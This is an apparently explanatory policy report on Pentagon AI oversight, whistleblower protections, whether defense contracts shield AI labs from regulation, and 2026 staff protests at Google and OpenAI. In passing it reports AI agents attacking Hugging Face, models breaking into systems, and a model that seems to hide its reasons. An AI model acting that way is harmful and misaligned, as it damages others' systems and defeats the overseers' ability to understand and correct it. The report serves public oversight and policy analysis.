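On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" program, meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes the GAO's survey of ten officials building ten AI projects for tasks such as recognizing targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles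 for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and these ten projects can't represent them all. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. The NPR story doesn't connect any of the answers to a particular lab's model. Finding risks can be a sign that a team is testing properly. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because if the lab can't see how people use its model, the military has to monitor that use itself.

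The GAO also found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the council where officials discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the GAO that during that gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have helped with.

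By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to that plan and other policies instead of its own disclosure rules.

### Who may look at the secrets

The Pentagon has good reasons to hide some details. An enemy who learned that a model mistakes a certain decoy for a missile launcher could build hundreds of those decoys. An official planning an illegal search could evade the filters by learning which phrases set them off. But safety researchers also want facts that would help an enemy very little, such as whether an independent team tested a model, or how many requests the filters blocked last year.

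In a memo on using AI to manage sensitive information, the Pentagon blamed its outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction", according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

The Pentagon has weakened its internal oversight, which makes it harder to defend secrecy on the grounds that people with clearances inspect secret programs on the public's behalf. In August 2025, the office in charge of responsible AI began reporting to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also negotiates with the labs. It had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that "any lawful use" clauses shift the job of managing risk from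 the supplier to the government, so these cuts came just as the government was taking on more of that job.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate from outside the chain of command. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The office still published findings critical of Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal later that year, so it has kept some independence. Inspectors general can keep reports on secret programs secret, so outsiders may not know whether one has examined a lab's model.

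Congressional committees can demand secret briefings, and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the GAO review. But committees depend on what officials tell them, and Hegseth left the required discussion of milder measures out of his letters about Anthropic. The GAO can only make recommendations. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations in the October review, though it is too early to judge whether it will follow them. The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that the Pentagon hasn't always acted on recommendations it accepted.

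Judges can read classified evidence in private, but only after someone sues. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. If an official used a model on a classified network to compile someone's records, that person would face the same obstacle. Anthropic could sue over its exclusion because Hegseth announced it publicly.

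### Reporting a problem from the inside

A lab engineer with a clearance may be one of the few people able to see and understand a fault on a classified network. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors from retaliation if they report a breach of law related to the contract or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or a responsible manager at their own company. Congress extended similar protection to intelligence agency contractors in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden's leak.

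None of these laws lets her give secrets to a journalist or an uncleared researcher. They clearly cover an illegal search, but they may not cover some AI problems, such as a model that seems to hide its reasons, if nobody has been hurt and no rule broken. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but a state law can't authorize her to pass federal secrets to state officials.

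The government can also end her work by suspending her clearance, without touching her employment contract. Federal rules forbid this as punishment for a lawful report. But since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have generally refused to review the reasons for clearance decisions, so she would depend mostly on an inspector general or the government's own appeals process. Her employer may be reluctant to help if the report angers a customer that has already excluded one lab.

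A lab could lower this risk before it signs a contract. It could agree with the Pentagon on a cleared official, outside the unit that uses the model, whom its engineers may contact with technical concerns. It could also promise to keep paying anyone who loses a clearance after reporting a concern this way.

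## Whether supplying the military shields labs from regulation

One worry is that defense work discourages governments from writing rules that require AI labs to fix dangerous faults, or from enforcing them against companies whose models they use. Without such rules, a lab engineer who reports a fault can achieve little.

Some rules apply to AI developers whoever their customers are, such as requirements to test models and report incidents. Others limit what the armed forces may do with AI. A lab could escape the first kind because it is useful to the state, and the Pentagon could escape the second.

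### How a shield would work

The dependence argument has four steps. Officials come to rely on a lab's models for work they can't easily interrupt. A proposed rule, or a penalty for breaking an existing one, would delay those models or make them less useful. The officials who rely on the models have some influence over the decision. They use it to weaken the rule or stop the penalty, possibly without the lab asking.

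SpaceX is an example of a supplier the government depends on heavily. After Trump threatened in June 2025 to cancel Elon Musk's federal contracts, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the company's rockets and satellites. But this dependence protected SpaceX from losing business, which is different from protecting it from regulation.

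AI models are easier to replace than rockets. The Pentagon moved nearly all its classified work off Claude in about six months, and it now has several suppliers, so it depends less on any one lab. Suppose four labs share its work equally, and each can take over another's share within a month. Suspending one lab would disrupt a quarter of the work for a month. A law requiring three months of tests before any new model is released would delay the newest models from all four, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid the delay by switching suppliers. So dependence should leave officials fairly willing to punish a single lab but reluctant to accept rules for the whole industry. The supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic fits the first half of this prediction, though officials were punishing the company for its contract terms, not a safety lapse.

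The second step of the argument is the weakest. A lab can publish a safety plan or report an incident without taking a model offline, so officials who depend on the model have little reason to oppose rules requiring either. They have much more reason to oppose mandatory approval before release or a regulator that can halt a deployment.

People also move between the labs and the military. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, among them Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Palantir's Shyam Sankar. An official who hopes to work for a lab may go easy on it, but there is no public case of such a person getting a rule weakened. A former NSA director may also make a lab more careful about spies.

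If a lab's military contract sets red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, legislators may think new laws on them are unnecessary. Axios warned in April that without new laws, the contracts would remain open to loopholes and workarounds. Laws also often exempt activities for national security reasons, and an exemption written for the military may end up covering some of its suppliers' work.

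### How defense work could bring more rules

A large buyer can demand safeguards that no law requires. For example, the General Services Administration's clause allows the government to test a model and suspend its use. Purchasing terms cover only what the government buys, but a lab might find it cheaper to build one product that meets them than to maintain two.

Officials who use the models may also become alarmed by them. The White House set up its voluntary testing program, under Executive Order 14409, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good models were becoming at hacking. Emil Michael was also worried about such models. The people who defend military networks are better placed than most critics to persuade a president if a model like that worries them.

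Defense work also attracts attention that ordinary business sales don't. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios in April that congressional offices had been in touch more often in recent weeks. But he thought Congress was paying too little attention to the "deepening linkage" between a technology built entirely by private companies and the world's most powerful military.

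### Congress and military AI

Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI in April 2026. By early December it had drafted some but passed none.

The most detailed draft is in the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defense policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It spells out what a system needs to meet Directive 3000.09's vague standard of human judgment:

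- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do the job
- a way to intervene or shut the system down, and fail-safes for taking manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- compliance with the law of war, treaties and Pentagon policy

The text would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

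These provisions would matter for the labs' contracts. OpenAI's published limit on weapons depends on a policy, much of which Hegseth could now loosen. If Congress wrote that policy into law, he couldn't, which would strengthen the limit without any change to the contract.

The draft also supports military use of AI. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorsed its embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft's protections for Americans against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals, and it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

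The House version has the same mixture. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the bill would set up a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, and a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of new models.

Neither text is law, and the delay has little to do with AI suppliers. The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a motion to start debate on the Senate bill had won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democratic senators wrote most of the AI limits in that bill, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats voted against the motion, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

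Defense ties may still have shaped the draft. But a committee that equips the armed forces tends to want them to have new technology, and it would probably have supported that even if the models came from a government laboratory. The committee's role explains the weak surveillance language less well. The missing detail there could be a compromise, since the Republican majority accepted a text based on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

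In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong limits in the final bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that the bills would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress didn't finish by then. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so if the limits fail this winter, one of the people who wrote them will lead the next attempt. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and his House counterpart, Adam Smith, has promised more oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts with private companies.

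### Two laws with a military exemption

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exemption applies to particular uses rather than whole companies, so it is narrower than the shield critics describe. A lab that sells a model to the French army still has to obey the Act when it sells the model to French businesses, and a system sold for both purposes falls under the Act. Only a version built purely for security customers, as a government variant might be, is exempt.

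Frontier labs' defense contracts didn't cause the EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems. The European Commission's first draft already left out purely military systems in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final exclusion also covers national security, because the EU's treaties leave that to the member states and governments negotiating the Act insisted on keeping it that way. Still, the exclusion gives labs some incentive to make separate military versions of their models.

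California's law on frontier models has a similar carve-out. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a safety report before they deploy a new frontier model, according to an article in Lawfare. They must also report serious incidents. But *California SB 53* (2025) excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, which is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Without that exclusion, a literal reading of the definition might include an autonomous weapon, because the risk can arise from a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder if a person did it.

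A lab's California framework can therefore leave out possible harm from lawful military use, but not from unlawful use. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exemption among several changes to the bill, along with exemptions for publicly available information and for falls in share prices. It doesn't attribute the change to any lab. American states have very limited power to regulate the federal government, so legislators would have had a good reason for the exemption even if no lab had sold anything to the Pentagon.

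### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
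2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

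The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
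| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards exist. The companies write the standards themselves, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. An auditor without a security clearance also couldn't check how the controls work on a classified network.

Meta and Anthropic got the same terms in the accord as OpenAI and Google, although Meta had no classified agreement with the Pentagon in May and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. This counts against reading the accord as a reward for defense work, which critics could do because it let companies that the Pentagon needs promise to police themselves in place of a law.

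Fear of losing ground to other countries explains the light regulation better than defense work does. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks before he signed his June order, because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Defense ties may contribute to that worry, since officials who buy models for the armed forces are likely to care about the lead. But a president could have the same worry even if the Pentagon bought nothing from the labs.

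### Investigations and state laws

Supplying the Pentagon has not prevented investigations of AI labs. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was under contract to the Pentagon throughout. Neither inquiry has led to a penalty so far, and any protection from defense work might only become visible when penalties are decided.

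The administration has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy under which federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

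Weakening state laws would help the Pentagon's suppliers, but the campaign against them doesn't follow military needs. Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. In February 2026 the White House also opposed a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the White House's letter opposing the bill and mentions no defense argument. An administration that dislikes regulation would oppose both measures with or without Pentagon contracts.

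The timing suggests the same conclusion. On 1 July 2025, two weeks before the Pentagon announced its awards to the four labs, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the push for a freeze came before the awards. After the awards, California passed SB 53, which was aimed at most of the same companies. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

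Lobbying is another plausible cause, and its record is mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's estimate that overriding state laws would produce about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035, based on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread. The industry still lost the Senate vote, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the group had asked him to veto.

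In Washington, the main bill on frontier labs is becoming stricter. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants stronger state laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December.

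OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and Anthropic has published a legislative proposal. A company would have less reason to do this if it believed its military contracts protected it from regulation. But a lab can also support a national law because it would replace stricter state laws, or because smaller rivals would struggle to comply, so general support is weak evidence that labs don't feel protected. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025, before the legislature passed it, is stronger evidence because the company was accepting specific duties.

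Nvidia has a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but chief executive Jensen Huang's close relationship with Trump better explains the company's apparent protection from regulation. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling to China. According to the *New York Times*, the investigation lasted until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after a security scandal, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang. National security officials generally want fewer advanced chips to reach China, so protection based on defense work should have favored a tougher line on exports.

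### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known American example of one agency both promoting and regulating a technology. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project, and it built the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license it and protect the public. The civilian industry had close ties to the military. Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, then supplied the one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant. The Navy's Admiral Hyman Rickover supervised the work at Shippingport.

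The conflict between the two jobs appeared quickly. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers thought too little was known to be sure it would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the public. Labor unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

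Congress also helped the industry. In 1957 it capped the damages that companies would have to pay after an accident, because insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. A single joint committee was responsible for most congressional oversight, and its members tended to be enthusiastic about nuclear power. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the AEC found that a large accident could do far more damage than an earlier study had estimated, but the commission didn't publish their results until 1973.

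The AEC lost its authority after a dispute about emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water failed to reach the model core as planned. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety standards. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion and weapons to a new energy research agency. The oil crisis also contributed to the split, since President Nixon wanted an agency that could develop new sources of energy.

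When the government separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, civilian reactors got a separate regulator, but nuclear weapons plants, where the government was the customer and secrecy was strictest, did not. The agency that ran the weapons plants, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, continued to police its own contractors. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

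The comparison fits the labs' public models poorly. The AEC could refuse a reactor a license, but no federal agency licenses AI models, so the Pentagon has no regulator to corrupt or overrule. The government also invented nuclear reactors and owned the fuel, whereas the labs built their models with private money and sell them mostly to civilians. The comparison fits better inside the government. The NSA tests models for dangerous hacking abilities while reportedly using one of them, and Michael's office at the Pentagon buys models, negotiates with the labs and supervises the staff in charge of responsible AI.

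The AEC's history also bears on whether Congress should create a special committee on AI, as some Democrats want. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Their motive may be selfish, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows the danger of leaving oversight to a few members who grow fond of the technology.

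### What would show a causal effect

The ideal evidence would be a document in which an official opposes a rule or penalty because the military needs the company's models. Internal documents are sometimes released. Anthropic's lawsuits made public the memo that justified the company's exclusion, and new committee chairs with subpoena power could demand others.

Without documents, outsiders can compare how the government treats suppliers and other labs after similar conduct. Two comparisons from 2026 give conflicting evidence. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded, to cut off foreign users of two models, while the White House only asked OpenAI, a supplier, to limit GPT-5.6. That difference would fit a shield, but Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's had yet to launch. Later that summer, both companies disclosed break-ins by their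 models, but only OpenAI faced Hawley's inquiry. Its incident was larger, which may explain the difference.

There are too few labs, each of them unusual, for a statistical test to settle whether supplying the military shields them from regulation, but the wording of the next federal laws might. If Congress exempts models on classified networks from reporting and audits, the reason could be ordinary military secrecy, as in the European law. If it exempts a company's public models because the company also supplies the Pentagon, that would be hard to explain by ideology or competition with China, since both would apply equally to labs that don't sell to the military.

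## Whether defense work drives safety researchers away

If Congress doesn't write rules for the labs, much of the work of keeping their models safe falls to the labs' own staff. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, train refusals, build filters and look for signs of deception. Few people have done this work on a frontier model, so a lab that lost several safety researchers at once would struggle to replace them quickly.

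Staff are also a check on management, because an executive who expects important researchers to quit over a contract has a reason to turn it down or ask for better terms. But researchers have more influence when they threaten to quit than when they do, because a researcher who has resigned can't object to the next contract, and the lab may hire a replacement who objects less to defense work.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recalls thinking that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing about ten of the stars who build its main models, or perhaps only one, would damage the business. A safety researcher's departure may hurt the public more than the company, so the staff with the best reasons to object may have little power over a contract.

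### Project Maven

In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew its 18-month contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program. Thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Some staged a walkout and several resigned. Google also announced that it would not support AI for weapons.

Even then, protest didn't always work. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, according to *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Microsoft bid anyway and won. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that working with the military would let the company join the debate about using new technology responsibly. OpenAI makes a similar argument today.

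### What AI professionals told surveys

Protests don't show how many people agree with the protesters. To find out, Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses.

Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% felt neutral and the rest felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative, according to CSET.

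The type of project made a big difference. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five invented contracts. Respondents were much more willing to take part in a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief (86%) than in one to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets (42%). Each figure comes from only about 20 people, so the 42% is eight respondents. When the researchers asked for the best reason not to do Pentagon work, 59% wrote about causing harm.

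The newest public survey of software engineers' views on military AI seems to be one RAND ran in 2021. It drew 1,178 responses from engineers who had graduated from top-ranked computer science universities or worked at large technology companies or defense contractors. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND asked which uses respondents were comfortable with, and it is easier to accept a use than to work on it oneself.

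Both surveys had very low response rates, 4% for CSET's according to its original report and 1.1% for RAND's, and people who didn't respond may think differently. A later CSET comparison lists 164 responses and a 1.4% rate for the same CSET survey, without explaining the change. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, and neither separates safety researchers from other engineers. They are decent evidence that most AI professionals don't reject defense work outright, but they can't show how a lab's safety team felt in 2026.

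Executives may be keener on defense work than their staff are. Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their leaders to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total later reached almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's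 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

Google staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines. The New York Times reported more than 100 signers, while Turner, who organized the petition, says there were about 250. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026), signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner counts 18 signatures from DeepMind, and Dean signed too.

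In the largest protest inside Google, more than 600 employees asked Pichai on 27 April to refuse classified work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) explains that they objected partly because classification would keep them from knowing how the military used their technology. Google signed its agreement the same day.

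The Google staff won no binding limits in that agreement, but they may have delayed it. A March New York Times article quoted by Turner reported that the signatures on the court brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google. The officials remembered Maven and feared that the company might back out again. Such influence can backfire by giving Google a reason to prove to the Pentagon that its employees don't decide its contracts.

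OpenAI renegotiated its terms within days and added the limit on surveillance with purchased data. Employees had protested, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much the employee protest contributed.

### Why staff have less power than in 2018

Current and former Google employees told Fortune that they had lost much of their influence over the company. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. After Maven, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize.

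An anonymous DeepMind researcher said in the same article that some employees hadn't heard of the April letter. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that managers had urged staff to trust that Google wouldn't give in, which may also have delayed the protesters.

Google also has more to lose than it did in 2018 because, as The Next Web points out, it now has a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It can tell its staff that OpenAI and xAI have accepted similar terms and that Anthropic was excluded for refusing.

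Layoffs probably frighten safety researchers less than other engineers, because rival labs want to hire them. OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left, and he declined. A researcher who can easily find another job can credibly threaten to leave, but Google can keep selling Gemini without her.

Even star researchers have trouble acting together. Turner had a few senior colleagues ready to back Dean, but he planned for Dean to be able to stop the deal alone. He feared Pichai could break up a larger group by offering its most senior members, say, $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would change anything.

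Google DeepMind staff in Britain have tried a more formal approach by campaigning for what would be the first union at a frontier lab, as Nolan (2026) reported in May in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Under British law, a union that wins compulsory recognition can make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not military contracts, so the union would need Google's consent to negotiate about them.

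### Who resigned, and why

Several well-known people left Google and OpenAI in 2026, but few of them blamed a defense deal, and only one of those who did was a safety researcher.

| Person | Job | Stated reason for leaving | Safety researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of robotics and consumer hardware, OpenAI | Too little deliberation before the Pentagon deal | No |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Google's classified deal | Yes |
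| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security, Google | "Management has lost its moral compass" | No |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Google | To found a company | No |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-lead of Gemini, Google | No defense motive reported; went to OpenAI | No |
| John Jumper | Vice president, Google DeepMind | No defense motive reported; went to Anthropic | No |

Kalinowski wrote that AI has "an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judges and killing without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026).

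Turner had reasons for leaving besides the contract. His campaign began after Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people in January and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. By February he expected Google to sign with the Pentagon and was already wondering whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. He thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed, so the deal brought forward a departure that might have happened anyway.

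When he published his essay, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the Google deal, Mayrhofer, whose field is phone security. There may be more, since Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning.

There is little evidence that Dean left Google in protest over its defense work. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he left in August 2026, a little over three months after Google signed the classified deal. Turner has praised him for honoring the pledge but concedes that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon. According to Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in Dean's new company, which would be unusual if he had resigned in protest.

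Demis Hassabis, who signed the same pledge, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive that day and became its chairman. Nolan (2026) attributes DeepMind's troubles to stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout.

Many critics stay in their jobs. Andreas Kirsch wrote the day after the deal that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at DeepMind and wondered how he was supposed to do his work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Turner's essay, published at least two months later, still describes Kirsch as an employee. Turner thinks people who signed the 2018 pledge should explain why they are staying, renounce the pledge or quit, because otherwise managers learn that such promises can be ignored without consequence. But if everyone who objected left, managers would face no internal opposition to the next contract.

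The evidence that defense work drives safety researchers away is anecdotal, and the clearest case involves one man. Labs don't publish departures by team, and people who leave quietly to protect their careers won't appear in any count. Suppose a safety team of 50 normally loses eight people a year. If a defense deal drove out two more, outsiders probably wouldn't notice the increase.

### Who can get a clearance

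Some researchers may want to stay and monitor the military's use of a model but be unable to. The US government generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. A foreign citizen with rare expertise can sometimes get limited access to classified information for a particular task, but not to top secret information. A company also can't get clearances for its staff just in case, because it has to show that each person needs access for its government work.

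Getting a security clearance often takes many months, and longer if the applicant has relatives abroad. Labs release new models every few months, so a researcher who applies when a model reaches a classified network may not get her clearance until a newer model has replaced it.

In the CSET survey, 19% of respondents who reported their citizenship weren't US citizens. The share on a frontier lab's safety team could be higher, especially at DeepMind, which is based in London, but the labs don't publish these figures.

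Suppose a safety team of 40 matches the survey. About eight members aren't citizens. Of the other 32, about seven feel negative about Pentagon work and might not apply. If they don't, 25 people remain before the government rejects anyone, all of them positive or neutral about the work. The colleagues most likely to object to a military use would be among the 15 who can't see it. Real teams won't follow these proportions exactly, and some people with doubts would apply because they want to keep watch. But a lab that relies on volunteers for its cleared staff should expect them to be more comfortable with the military than the rest of the team.

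The split could also cause resentment, since uncleared researchers might be excluded from meetings where the most important questions about their own model are now discussed. A foreign researcher can't solve this by applying for a clearance, and she may prefer a lab where her citizenship doesn't limit her job.

Security clearances also put off people who are willing to do defense work. In the CSET survey, respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work often named clearance restrictions as a drawback, but only 6% of those who felt negative did. People who dislike the work for moral reasons have more serious objections than clearances.

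A clearance also makes resigning a less effective protest. Turner could publish a long account of why he left because he was objecting to a contract the press had already described. A cleared researcher who quit over something she saw on a classified network couldn't say what it was. Her colleagues would know only that she had left, and Google or OpenAI could plausibly give some other reason.

### Who defense work attracts

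Defense work can also help a lab recruit. When Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would do if their employer bid for one of the hypothetical contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project and 20% said they would avoid it. Respondents chose interesting problems most often as a benefit. Just under half chose the chance to influence the Pentagon, the reason a safety researcher would be most likely to give.

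People who had worked on Pentagon projects felt more positive about them than people who hadn't. The experience may have changed their minds, or the work may have attracted people who already supported it. There seems to be no public case of a safety researcher who joined a frontier lab because of its defense contracts, though someone who did would have less reason to announce it than someone who quit over them.

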